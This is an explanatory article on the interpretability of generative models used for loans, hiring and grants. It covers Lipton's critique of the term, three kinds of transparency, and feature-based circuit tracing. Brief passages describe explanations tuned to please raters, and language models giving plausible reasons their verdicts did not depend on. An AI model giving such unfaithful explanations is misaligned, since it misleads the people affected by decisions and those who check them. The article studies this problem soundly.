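# Interpretability of generative models and the explanation of black-box decisions in high-stakes settings

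## How generative models come to make decisions about people

A generative model is a computer model that produces new text, images or other content. The best known are large language models, which write text and are used in ChatGPT and its rivals. Banks, employers and public bodies have begun to use them for high-stakes decisions, those that seriously affect a person's health, liberty, income or rights, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. The people concerned often want to know why a decision went as it did. That is hard to answer because the model is a black box to nearly everyone involved, meaning they can see what goes in and what comes out but do not understand how the model turns one into the other. Researchers discuss this problem under the name of interpretability, a term with several meanings.

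Computers helped make decisions about people long before language models existed. The older method is still common in lending and is much easier to follow.

### Scores and thresholds

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) describes the usual set-up. In supervised learning, an algorithm uses a large collection of past cases, each an input paired with its known output, to produce a model that predicts the output for a new input. A decision rule then turns the prediction into an action, typically by comparing it with a threshold. For example, a spam filter discards any message whose spam score is high enough. Credit scoring works similarly. FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, trains its models with logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, on features such as a person's average account age, debt ratio and number of late payments.

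Take an invented applicant who wants to borrow £6,000. The applicant earns £28,000 a year, owes £12,600, has paid late twice in the past two years and has accounts that are four years old on average. A lender using logistic regression computes a weighted sum, s, and converts it into a probability of repayment, p:

s = 3.0 − 2.5 × (debts ÷ income) − 0.6 × (late payments) + 0.1 × (average account age)

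p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

The weights here are made up; a real model learns them from training data. For this applicant s is 1.075 and p is about 0.75, and the same inputs always give the same result. A lender that approves only at 0.80 or above would reject the application. Anyone who has the formula can see what each number contributed and work out that with one fewer late payment, p would have been 0.84 and the loan would have been approved.

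Real scoring models are often bigger than this. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that European supervisors held with 13 banks. For credit scoring, the banks mainly used models built from decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of splits. A few banks seemed to lack a full view of how some of their models reached their results. Thirteen banks is a small sample, and the supervisors warn against generalising from it. Black-box scoring models therefore predate language models, but a tree-based scorer still takes a fixed list of features and returns a number. The banks had generally developed their models in-house, and none of them let a model keep learning once it was in use.

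### From a prompt to "refuse"

A language model takes in text and produces text. Software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds that token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a paragraph. Developers train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions.

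Suppose the lender gives the same applicant's file to a language model. The file contains income, debts, payment record, postcode and a covering letter, in which the applicant explains that both late payments fell in a spring spent in hospital. The lender puts its lending policy above the file, with a request to answer "approve" or "refuse" and give reasons. The model answers "refuse" and gives three reasons: the debts are high for the income, two recent late payments point to difficulty with existing credit, and a further £6,000 would add to the strain. The reasons do not mention the postcode or the hospital stay.

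The lender's rule used to be a threshold in program code and is now a sentence in the prompt. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025) includes a sample prompt in which Ms Tang wants to borrow HK$200,000, her property is worth HK$1 million, and the bank lends up to 60% of a property's value. The model has to show step by step whether she qualifies.

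Suppose that, when the verdict is due, the model gives "refuse" a probability of 60% and "approve" 40%. The 60% is the probability of a word given the text so far, not a credit score. The online textbook *Large Language Models for Credit Risk* distinguishes a language model, which is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, from credit scoring, which estimates future default. The lender can check the 0.75 from the logistic regression against who actually repays. A bank can bring the language model's probabilities closer to estimates of default by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on the bank's own cases, but a general-purpose model has had no such training when the bank first gets it.

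A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the split stays at 60 to 40, and as T approaches zero the most likely token wins nearly every time. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.7 as the default for the models it tested. At that setting the split becomes roughly 64 to 36, so a lender who submitted this one file a hundred times would get "approve" about 36 times.

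Image generators are also generative models, but most of them start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture that fits the prompt is left. High-stakes use centres on language models because the records about a person and the resulting decision are both mostly text. These include models that can also read images, such as a scanned payslip.

### Where such models are in use

The best-documented recent case is one about public grants, which went to court and put the prompt on the record. In April 2025, staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) terminated more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. Some belonged to individual scholars who, by their own account, had to take leave from their jobs to do the work. The federal judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon,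 2026), describes how DOGE picked out grants that the endowment's own staff had not flagged. A DOGE employee, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT a short description of each one and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He asked for a yes or no followed by a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters.

Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT and testified to not knowing how it interpreted the term. Asked whether grants related to DEI, ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building codes. It also answered yes for a museum's request to replace its heating and air conditioning (Rogelberg, 2026, *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC*). Fox put ChatGPT's answers and explanations into the spreadsheets DOGE used to choose which grants to cancel. Judge McMahon held the terminations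 unlawful, partly on constitutional grounds and partly because DOGE had no authority to make them.

The fullest account of generative models in lending comes from a trial in which ten banks tested them under the supervision of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority. One bank fine-tuned a language model to judge whether small businesses were eligible for loans, and its prompt required the model to write out its reasoning along with the decision. The illustrative output compares the firm's revenue with the required minimum and its debt coverage with the policy threshold, notes no red flags in the transaction history, and ends in approval. Loan officers read these steps and could escalate a case when the reasoning looked flawed. Users rated over 70% of the credit assessments in the trial as valuable references, which measures how useful staff found the assessments, not how often they were right.

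The evidence on use outside trials is patchier. China Daily (2026) published figures from Jiangsu Su Merchants Bank, a digital bank that runs more than 90 applications on large models. One reads non-standard credit documents, and another is a "decisionmaking system" that covers loans from before approval to after payout and responds in milliseconds. A large model can't write a paragraph of reasons that quickly, so the system probably does something closer to scoring. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes banks that let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. *An approach to integrate generative artificial intelligence into automated credit decision making* (2025) describes a hybrid in which a numerical system sorts applications into approve, reject and manual review, and a generative model then adds a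 second analysis that includes regulation and the bank's internal norms.

In hiring, *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) repeats a claim that roughly 90% of employers "allegedly" use AI tools to filter and rank candidates, a figure that covers more than language models. It also mentions anecdotal evidence that some recruiters use language models without their employer's approval, which would not show up in any count. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) describes both ad-hoc use by individual recruiters and use at scale in recruitment pipelines. Both papers attribute the models' appeal to their ability to process free-text CVs as submitted.

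### What changes for anyone who wants an explanation

Free text also makes it harder to explain a decision and to keep information out of it. The logistic regression had three inputs, so it made sense to ask how much each one counted. The applicant's file has several hundred words, and any of them may have shifted the probability of "refuse", as may the letter's tone or spelling. A lender that wants to ignore postcode can delete a column from a fixed list of features, but in a letter it would have to find every phrase that reveals the neighbourhood. Some of the Hong Kong banks tried a filter that rewrites prompts before the model receives them, so that a question about "an elderly retiree" becomes one about a person with low risk tolerance and a fixed income. Someone has to list the phrases in advance, and the new wording still hints at age.

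Lipton described systems in which one model makes the predictions and a separate model is trained to explain them in words. A language model does both in one stream of tokens, and the order matters. Fox's prompt required the yes or no first, so the model had already written its verdict when it began the explanation. If the reasoning steps come first, as in the Hong Kong illustration, the model computes its verdict partly from them. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that asking a model to explain itself can make its answers less accurate. Whether the written reasons show what really produced the answer is contested.

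A second run may also produce a different answer, which someone who runs the question once and sees a single confident answer would not know. Luo and colleagues reproduce an example in which GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, had to choose the better-qualified nurse from short descriptions of a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it picked the woman 74% of the time. When the experimenters swapped only the sexes, it picked the older candidate, now a woman, in 70% of the trials.

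There may be reasons why the loan applicant's probability of refusal was 64%, but there is no reason why this particular draw produced a refusal. The lender can get almost the same output every time by setting the temperature to zero, but that hides how close the decision was, since the model would consistently output "refuse" whether the probability of refusal was 60% or 99%.

Small changes in wording can also change a generative model's output. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma from the input can be enough. The Hong Kong banks found that minor changes to their prompts could change the result significantly, and that it was hard to tell why a prompt worked on one occasion and failed on another. Two applicants with identical finances could get different answers because they punctuate differently, which could not happen with the logistic regression because it could not take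 punctuation as input.

A lender often cannot inspect the model it uses. With a closed model, it sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. The Monetary Authority notes that this limits customisation and gives the lender less insight into the model's architecture and updates. Luo and colleagues consider only methods that need no access to the weights, the numbers set during training, because such access is often infeasible. The 13 European banks knew that their scoring models did not change after deployment, but a bank that rents a language model may not know when the developer has changed it. Open models remove the obstacle of access because anyone can download their weights, but a bank that has these billions of numbers is still far from understanding them.

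### Who is asking

Three groups of people want different things from an explanation. The developer, who builds the model, wants to know where it goes wrong and what to change. In the loan case, that could mean finding out whether postcodes raise the probability of refusal across thousands of files. The user, here the loan officer, needs to know whether to accept or overrule the model's refusal in a single file. The affected person is the applicant. According to Lipton, someone in that position may want to make a stronger application next time, or to show that the decision rested on a false premise and get it overturned. This applicant would want to know whether the hospital stay affected the decision.

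An explanation that suits one group may be useless to another. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which a lay reader may find convincing while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. With language models, the developer's role also tends to be split between the company that trains the model and the lender's staff, who write the prompt, and neither sees the whole system.

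An explanation also may not reach the people it concerns. The acting chair of the humanities endowment, whose name appeared on the termination notices, testified to not knowing that ChatGPT had been involved. In the notice that McMahon reproduces, DOGE staff told grantees that their projects no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, but left out the explanation ChatGPT had written.

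## Lipton's critique of interpretability claims

Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist, argued that people who call a model interpretable often don't say what they mean by it. He first made the argument in *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, a blog post he wrote for KDnuggets in April 2015 as a PhD student in San Diego. In it, he questioned the popular belief that logistic regression is understandable while neural networks, which include language models, are black boxes. He presented a longer version, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, at a machine-learning workshop in 2016. Two magazines for computing professionals, ACM Queue and Communications of the ACM, published nearly identical revised versions in 2018.

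The 2018 magazine text differs in a few places from Lipton's earlier preprint. It opens with decisions about jobs, loans and bail, which until recently only people made, and includes the remark that predictive models "are not capable of reasoning at all". Lipton also added a complaint that researchers had avoided the question of what makes an explanation correct, sometimes by asking people which explanation they prefer. The 2018 text omits the preprint's passage on contesting decisions.

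### The argument

Lipton observes that researchers regularly call their models interpretable without defining the word. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) notes that sometimes the only proof they offer is an appealing picture.

To check whether researchers share an unwritten definition of interpretability, Lipton looked at what they wanted from it and which properties of a model they thought would provide it. Some researchers wanted trust, while others wanted clues about cause and effect. Some called a model interpretable because it was simple, some because each of its parts had a meaning, and some because another program could produce an explanation afterwards. Lipton concluded that the word refers to several ideas, so a claim of interpretability means little until its author says which one is meant.

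The variety of properties is better evidence for this than the variety of aims, because a decision-maker can have one property and lack another. The variety of aims would not be enough by itself, since people buy cars to commute, to race and to show off, and "car" still has one meaning. Lipton compares a person with a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs as the logistic regression in the loan example did. The linear model is simple, but it needs some added technique to give verbal explanations, and it does not explain what in the world its predictions depend on. Nobody can follow the workings of a loan officer's brain, but the officer can say why late payments worry lenders. Which of the two is more interpretable therefore depends on the definition.

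Others had complained before Lipton. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) mentions that the researcher Kodratoff called comprehensibility ill-defined in 1994 and appealed to academia and industry for an objective definition. The confusion had also reached lawmakers. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) quotes a 2017 House of Lords review, which noted that expert witnesses sometimes used "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably.

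### Why people ask for interpretability

Lipton argues that people want interpretable models because the usual tests leave out something they care about. A developer trains a supervised model to make as few errors as possible on past cases, then scores it on cases held back from training. The score depends only on the model's predictions and the correct answers, so someone who has the score and still asks for an interpretation must want something the score does not measure.

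A model can score well without learning what its developers intended. If the only orange objects in a collection of photographs are basketballs, an image classifier may learn to label anything orange a basketball, and it will still do well on held-back photographs from the same collection. Other goals are hard to score. An employer wants a hiring model to pick productive people ethically and legally, but nobody knows how to write a formula for ethics. If such a formula existed, the developer could solve the problem by adding it to the training objective.

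This fits the humanities grants well. Justin Fox could not have measured ChatGPT's accuracy, even in principle, without first deciding what counted as related to DEI. The thesis probably does not cover every request for an explanation, though. In *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of philosophical work on the subject, Beisbart and Räz (2022) suggest that people affected by a decision want the reasons that justify it. A lender might owe an applicant those reasons even if its model met all the lender's goals.

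The title of *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* comes from an imaginary researcher who insists that doctors will reject a neural network's diagnosis unless it comes with an explanation. Lipton replies that few researchers have asked what doctors and others want. Lipton found five aims for interpretability in the published work.

Trust is the most ambiguous of them. Trusting a model may mean expecting it to perform well, in which case good test results are enough and interpretability adds nothing. People may also feel more at ease with a model they understand, whether or not that understanding is useful. Or they may want confidence that the model will serve their real goals where these differ from the training objective. A police force might trust a model to forecast crime rates accurately but not to allow for racial bias in its training data, or for the way its forecasts perpetuate a cycle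 of incarceration by sending more officers to some neighbourhoods.

Trusting a model can also mean being willing to hand over control to it, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong. Suppose a loan officer and a model judge the same 100 applications and each gets 90 right. If they get the same ten wrong, the officer loses nothing by letting the model decide. If the model's ten errors are all on applications the officer judged correctly, the officer's review could catch every one, which is a reason to keep the officer involved. This comparison requires only a list of decisions and outcomes. Neither it nor checking the test record requires an explanation, so a developer who promises trust through explanations needs to say which kind of trust they mean.

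Some researchers interpret models in the hope of learning about causes. A simple model may pick up a strong association between the drug thalidomide and birth defects, or between smoking and lung cancer, but an unrecorded factor can also produce such an association. Interpreting the model may suggest a hypothesis, which scientists have to test by other means.

Another aim Lipton identifies is transferability, a model's ability to keep working when conditions change. A hospital model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, for example, was relying on the extra care they received. In lending, applicants can change the conditions. Someone who owes £1,500 on credit cards with a combined limit of £3,000 is using 50% of the available credit. If the card companies raise the limit to £5,000, the figure falls to 30% and the credit score may improve, although the person is no better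 able to repay. FICO acknowledges that people can manipulate their ratings and suggests guides to improving them.

When a person makes the final decision, the aim may be only to give that person useful information. Lipton calls this aim informativeness. A diagnostic model could point a doctor to similar past cases, which may help even if they reveal nothing about how the model works.

The last aim, fair and ethical decision-making, is closest to the loan applicant's concerns. Predictions of reoffending already help determine whom to release and whom to detain, but high accuracy gives little assurance that they do not discriminate by race. The reason for a decision can also determine whether it is lawful, as when an employer rejects someone because of race.

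The preprint goes further here than the magazine versions. Lipton noted that new European rules suggested people should be able to contest automated decisions, and gave two conditions for an explanation that would help them do so. It must present clear reasoning based on falsifiable claims, and there must be some natural way to challenge those claims and change the decision if they are false. The language model's reasons for refusing the loan meet the first condition fairly well. The applicant can check the late payments against the record, and can use proof of the hospital stay to answer the inference that they "point to difficulty with existing credit". The reasons meet the second condition only if the lender accepts the rebuttal and is prepared to reverse the refusal.

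### What Lipton concluded

Lipton concludes that, contrary to popular belief, linear models are not always more interpretable than deep neural networks, which have many layers of calculation. The KDnuggets post describes a logistic regression that diagnoses diabetes from thousands of inputs. With only a few inputs, a program could turn the largest contributions into a sentence about the patient's sugar intake and body mass. With a very large number, the evidence may be spread across so many inputs that such a sentence would leave out almost all of it. If 10,000 inputs contributed equally, the top five would account for 0.05% of the score.

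The weights can mislead too. Adding the patient's blood glucose, a much better predictor, to the diabetes model shifts weight away from sugar intake. In a model with very many inputs, something that should count towards diabetes may even get a negative weight. One clear advantage of linear models is that mathematicians can prove their training will settle on a single solution. But to match a deep network's accuracy, linear models often need inputs that engineers have combined and transformed so heavily that they mean little to a reader.

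Lipton also asks anyone who claims interpretability to define it and support the claim. Developers can demonstrate some form of transparency directly from the model, but if they offer post-hoc explanations, they have to state what the explanations are for and give evidence that they achieve it. FICO gives interpretability as a reason for choosing logistic regression. By Lipton's standard, it would have to specify, for example, whether it means that statisticians can check the weights or that borrowers can understand their scores.

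Few researchers seem to test their explanations on the people who are supposed to understand them. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with terms that suggested tests on people, and 128 of those reported such a test, or 0.7% of the total. The search would have missed papers that mention their tests only in the main text, but even ten times as many would be only 7%.

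The 0.7% figure reflects a stricter standard than Lipton's, because someone who claims only that a training procedure is well understood does not need to test it on people. A more worrying finding is that 109 of the 237 relevant papers whose terms suggested tests on people contained none. Many of the tests that were run were weak. In some, participants did little more than say whether they found the method explainable, and in others they compared it with something obviously worse.

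Lipton's remaining conclusions are warnings, one of which is against giving up accuracy for transparency too readily. Some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model that could match or surpass people at complex tasks. A developer who builds a simpler model to win doctors' trust may set back the longer-term goal of better health care, and the doctors' reluctance may only be an institutional bias against new methods. Whether a simpler model is less accurate needs testing case by case. But the 2015 post gives a reason to expect some conflict between accuracy and transparency. People often turn to machine learning because no simple rule works, and then there may be no short summary of what the model has learned.

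Lipton's other warning is that post-hoc explanations can mislead, especially when developers tune them to please people. A program rewarded for explanations that people like may learn to produce plausible but false ones. People also give such explanations, and Lipton cites journalists and social scientists who showed that talk of "leadership" or "originality" in admissions often disguised discrimination by race or gender.

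### Whether the word is still useful

If "interpretability" means so many things, researchers could stop using the word. Lipton came close to suggesting this in 2017, when he urged them to move past the word and decide which definitions to focus on, but in the 2018 text he asks only that they qualify their claims. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan argues that they should pursue the underlying goals directly. Beisbart and Räz think this conclusion is hasty. They suggest that interpretability may be useful in the way money is, as a means to many different ends. That seems plausible for developers, who often don't know in advance what they will need to fix.

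Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, tried instead to give the word a single meaning. They argue that even a very complex neural network is explainable, because a full account of its calculations would explain its output, however long that account was. But people may not understand such an explanation, so they define interpreting as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. For instance, if an account of how a network classified a breast scan refers to a variable *v*, someone can interpret it by replacing *v* with "radiologically white tissue" throughout.

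This definition covers many of the methods in use, but Beisbart and Räz object that it departs from how people use the word. Computer scientists who want interpretability usually have a model they don't understand and don't yet have an explanation to simplify. Lipton's demand also still applies under this definition. Erasmus and colleagues accept that an explanation may be clear to an engineer but obscure to a radiologist or patient, so a developer who claims to have made an explanation more understandable still has to say for whom, and how they know.

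The word "interpretability" means little until someone specifies which aspect they mean, just as "safe" means little until someone says safe from what. Beisbart and Räz point out that people care about different aspects of interpretability, but whether a method has properly addressed a particular aspect is a matter of fact.

Researchers have accepted Lipton's diagnosis more readily than they have acted on it. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, cited it when they observed that lawyers, regulators and philosophers agree that explainable AI is important, but very few check what the others mean by it. In March 2026, a survey of brain-imaging research, *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, still found no formal definition of interpretability in the field. Another survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026),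 covers only models designed to be understandable from the start, yet it sorts the methods under five principles, including aligning the model with concepts and dividing it into separate modules.

### From predictive to generative models

Lipton wrote about supervised learning, but his argument about the word "interpretable" does not depend on that setting. The claim "our language model is interpretable" is as vague as the earlier claims about supervised models.

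The gap between training and real goals has, if anything, grown. The logistic regression for loans learned from records of repayment, whereas a general-purpose language model gets the lender's goals only through the prompt. The lender can infer little about its own loans from a published test score unless it also tests the model on files with known outcomes. Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Lipton doubted that reinforcement learning would solve the problem, because it also needs a well-defined measure of success, which people struggle to provide for goals such as fairness.

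The comparison with linear models applies less well to language models. Lipton could argue that an enormous linear model is harder to follow than a compact neural network, but hardly any lender's scoring formula is larger than a language model with billions of weights.

The remark that models cannot reason is out of date for language models, which can now work through long problems step by step. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton asked how software that does not know what a loan is can decide who gets one. If people insisted on a decision-maker that understood loans, no interpretation technique could make a supervised model acceptable to them. A language model can describe what a loan is and why lenders care about income, so it might now meet that demand. But its explanations are harder to judge, because a model that can write sensibly about lending can give a sensible reason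 for almost any refusal, whether or not the refusal depended on that reason.

Lipton disputes the argument, made by some critics of interpretability research, that models should not have to explain their decisions because people cannot explain theirs. Every speaker at a conference can explain why they submitted a paper, he replies, and the critics themselves still ask other people for reasons. But he concedes that people lie, and that how they reach a decision may be separate from how they explain it. That concession matters more now that models, like people, give their reasons in fluent prose.

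Lipton's warning about explanations tuned to please also applies more directly now than it did in 2018, because developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their answers, including explanations. The users' ratings of credit assessments in the Hong Kong trial were also the kind of evidence Lipton criticized.

Researchers who study how language models work internally also make claims that go beyond their evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, propose matching each claim to the type of study behind it. Observing that a component is active during a certain behaviour supports only a claim of association. Switching the component off supports a claim about the effect on the model's output, typically averaged over a set of prompts. Claims about what the model would have written for a particular prompt under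 a change nobody made remain largely unverifiable.

### Rewriting "our model explains its decisions"

Suppose a company offers the lender a language model with the slogan "our model explains its decisions". The slogan could mean at least four things, and each requires different evidence.

| What the slogan might mean | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The model writes a reason next to each verdict | A look at some of its output |
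| The reasons name the facts that the verdict depended on | Changing those facts changes the verdict, and changing other facts does not |
| Loan officers catch more wrong verdicts when they read the reasons | A comparison with officers who see only the verdicts |
| Applicants can use the reasons to get a wrong refusal reversed | A record of wrong refusals that applicants challenged successfully |

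A version that met Lipton's standard might read as follows, with invented figures:

> When our model refuses an application, it lists up to three facts from the file. These are post-hoc explanations for loan officers who want to know which facts the refusal depended on. They do not show how the model works. We tested them on 500 refused files and ran every version of each file 20 times. The model refused the original files in 85% of runs. When we changed the listed facts to meet the lending policy, it refused in 30%. When we instead improved the same number of unlisted facts, it refused in 80%. We have not tested whether officers make better decisions with these explanations, or whether applicants can use them to challenge a refusal.

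This is longer and less flattering, but the lender can use it. The named facts clearly matter much more than the others. But the model still refuses in 30% of runs after every stated reason is removed, so the explanations leave something out. The lender can ask the company what that is before buying.

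## Three senses in which a model can be transparent

Transparency means knowing how a model works, and *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* divides it into three notions. Simulatability means that a person can work through the whole model, from input to output, in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning a person can understand. Algorithmic transparency means that people understand the training procedure well enough to know what it will produce.

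A model can be transparent in one of these senses without the others, as three invented models for the same loan decision show. The simplest is a scorecard that starts every applicant with 50 points. It subtracts ten points for each late payment in the past two years and one for every three percentage points of the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, then adds two for each year of average account age. The lender approves anyone with at least 30 points. The applicant who wanted £6,000 has two late payments, debts of 45% of income and accounts that are four years old on average. Their score is 50 − 20 − 15 + 8 = 23, so the lender refuses the loan.

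The next model is a decision tree with 4,095 nodes. Of these, 2,047 contain a yes-or-no question, such as whether the applicant has paid late more than once, and 2,048 contain a verdict. Every applicant goes through 11 questions to reach a verdict. The last model is a large language model with 100 billion parameters.

### Working through a model by hand

The scorecard is easy to simulate. It takes three steps to work out the points, three to add them up and one to compare the total with 30.

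The language model fails by a wide margin. If it is dense, meaning that it uses every parameter for every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of about 200 billion operations. A person who did one operation a second without a break would need over 6,300 years to produce one token. They would also have to process the applicant's file before producing an answer, and a file of 600 tokens would take 3.8 million years.

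The tree is harder to classify because it is large but each prediction follows only a short path through it. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and one on the computation needed for a single prediction.

| Model | Size of the whole model | Steps for one decision | Time at one step a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | 5 numbers | 7 | 7 seconds |
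| Decision tree | 2,047 questions | 11 | 11 seconds |
| Dense language model | 100 billion parameters | 200 billion per token | 6,300 years per token |
| Language model that uses 3% of its parameters for each token | 1 trillion parameters | 60 billion per token | 1,900 years per token |

If the tree doubled in size, each applicant would face only one more question. An applicant can check a refusal by going through the few questions they faced, but a supervisor who wants to know whether the tree ever penalises people for being young has to read the whole tree.

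The size of a language model also doesn't determine how much computation a run takes. The model in the last row is ten times the size of the dense one but needs less than a third of the operations. Writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning before a verdict doesn't make a model any bigger, but a person would have 1,000 more tokens to work through.

How much time is reasonable is a matter of opinion, but Lipton argues that human cognition is so limited that opinions can differ by only several orders of magnitude. The language model would take too long by any standard in that range, since someone who spent a full working year of 2,000 hours on it would finish less than 0.004% of the calculations for one token.

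A computer with the model's weights can repeat the calculation in moments. An auditor can use this to check that the model produces the output the lender reported, but not to learn why. A person who spent 6,300 years doing the calculation by hand might not learn much more, because the result of an easy step such as multiplying 0.0131 by −0.72 means nothing by itself.

### Giving each part a meaning

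Decomposability requires that people can understand what each part of the model means, including its inputs. If one line of the scorecard were "bureau factor 17", an unexplained number bought from a data company, anyone could still add up the score, but the card would no longer be decomposable because readers wouldn't know what that line measured.

Even when the inputs are familiar, a weight can change when the developer adds another input, as in the diabetes model. In Lipton's other example, a model predicts flu partly from whether a person has had a flu shot. The weight on the shot may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

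Suppose, for example, that 800 of 1,000 vulnerable people get vaccinated, but only 200 of 1,000 other people do. The vaccine halves the risk in both groups, from 20% to 10% among the vulnerable and from 4% to 2% among the rest. Then 84 of the 1,000 vaccinated people catch flu, compared with 72 of the 1,000 unvaccinated. A model whose only input is vaccination will give it a positive weight, as if the vaccine caused flu. If the developer adds an input for vulnerability, the weight on vaccination turns negative.

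The ten points the scorecard deducts for a late payment have the same limitation. They are the difference in score between two people with equal debts and equally old accounts when only one has paid late, and that difference could change if the lender added another factor to the scorecard.

The tree is fairly decomposable, even though nobody can hold all of it in mind, because each node can have a plain description. Lipton gives the example of a node for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. But a question near the bottom of the tree applies only to the applicants who reach it, and having old accounts may help in one branch and hurt in another.

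Some researchers try to build neural networks out of parts that have a meaning from the start. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* argues that these designs often make only one part of the network understandable. In one type, the network answers a question by running a readable sequence of modules with names such as "find" and "filter". But each module is a black box, with little guarantee that it does what its name suggests.

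### From neurons to features

A language model's inputs are readable words, but its internal parts are much harder to name. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025), describes two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, so that the word "refuse" can depend on a sentence in the covering letter. MLP layers process the information at each token with neurons, small units that each combine their inputs into one number, called an activation.

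A typical neuron in a language model responds to several unrelated things, so neurons are hard to label, even though they would be the natural choice. Researchers suspect that this is partly due to superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them.

A model with two neurons can represent three concepts. For example, a late payment might produce the activations (1, 0), a hospital stay (−0.5, 0.87) and a postcode (−0.5, −0.87). Someone who sees only the first neuron's activation of −0.5 cannot tell whether the text is about a hospital stay or a postcode, but the two activations together identify the concept. If all three concepts occurred together, their activations would cancel out, so the arrangement works only because most concepts are absent from most passages.

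A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes a list of activations, x, and turns it into a longer list, f, in which nearly every entry is zero. Then it tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Vf + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to bring the rebuilt activations x̂ close to x, with a penalty for having many entries of f above zero. In the example, the rows of W could be the three concepts' activations, and b and c could be zero. The hospital stay would then give f = (0, 1, 0), with one entry for each concept.

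Researchers call the entries of f "features". These differ from the features of a credit score, which are inputs that a person chose. To label a feature in f, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and look for what the passages have in common.

The features are not always the ones people want. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe features that are too narrow or miss some cases, such as one for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. They also wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

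### Tracing one answer

Features show which concepts are active in a model, but not how those concepts lead to an answer. Ameisen and colleagues study this with attribution graphs, which show how features influence each other and the output for a single prompt.

They begin with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, but a transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer. They replace all the MLP layers with transcoders to get a "replacement model" made of features. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token.

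To study a prompt, the researchers keep the original model's attention patterns fixed and add an error term wherever the replacement's output differs from the original's. With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of the connection from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times a weight. For example, an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 contribute 0.6. The sum of all such contributions determines whether the receiving feature activates and how strongly.

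Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes those with little influence on the output. The researchers then group related features by hand and draw a simplified diagram.

Lindsey and colleagues applied this method to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completed with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". This is evidence that the model did more than recall an answer memorised from a similar sentence. The graph also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operated alongside the two-step route.

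A graph of a replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original, so the researchers tested it on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Haiku uses the Texas step, because the last result would be hard to explain if Haiku had only memorised "Austin".

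### How much the tracing captures

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those, they say, they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues give more precise figures for a smaller, 18-layer model. Without the error terms, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the test was harder than ordinary text. In a representative graph, features supplied 80% of the input to the important nodes, and error terms supplied the rest. The score was 61% on a stricter measure that counts only paths from prompt to output that run entirely through features.

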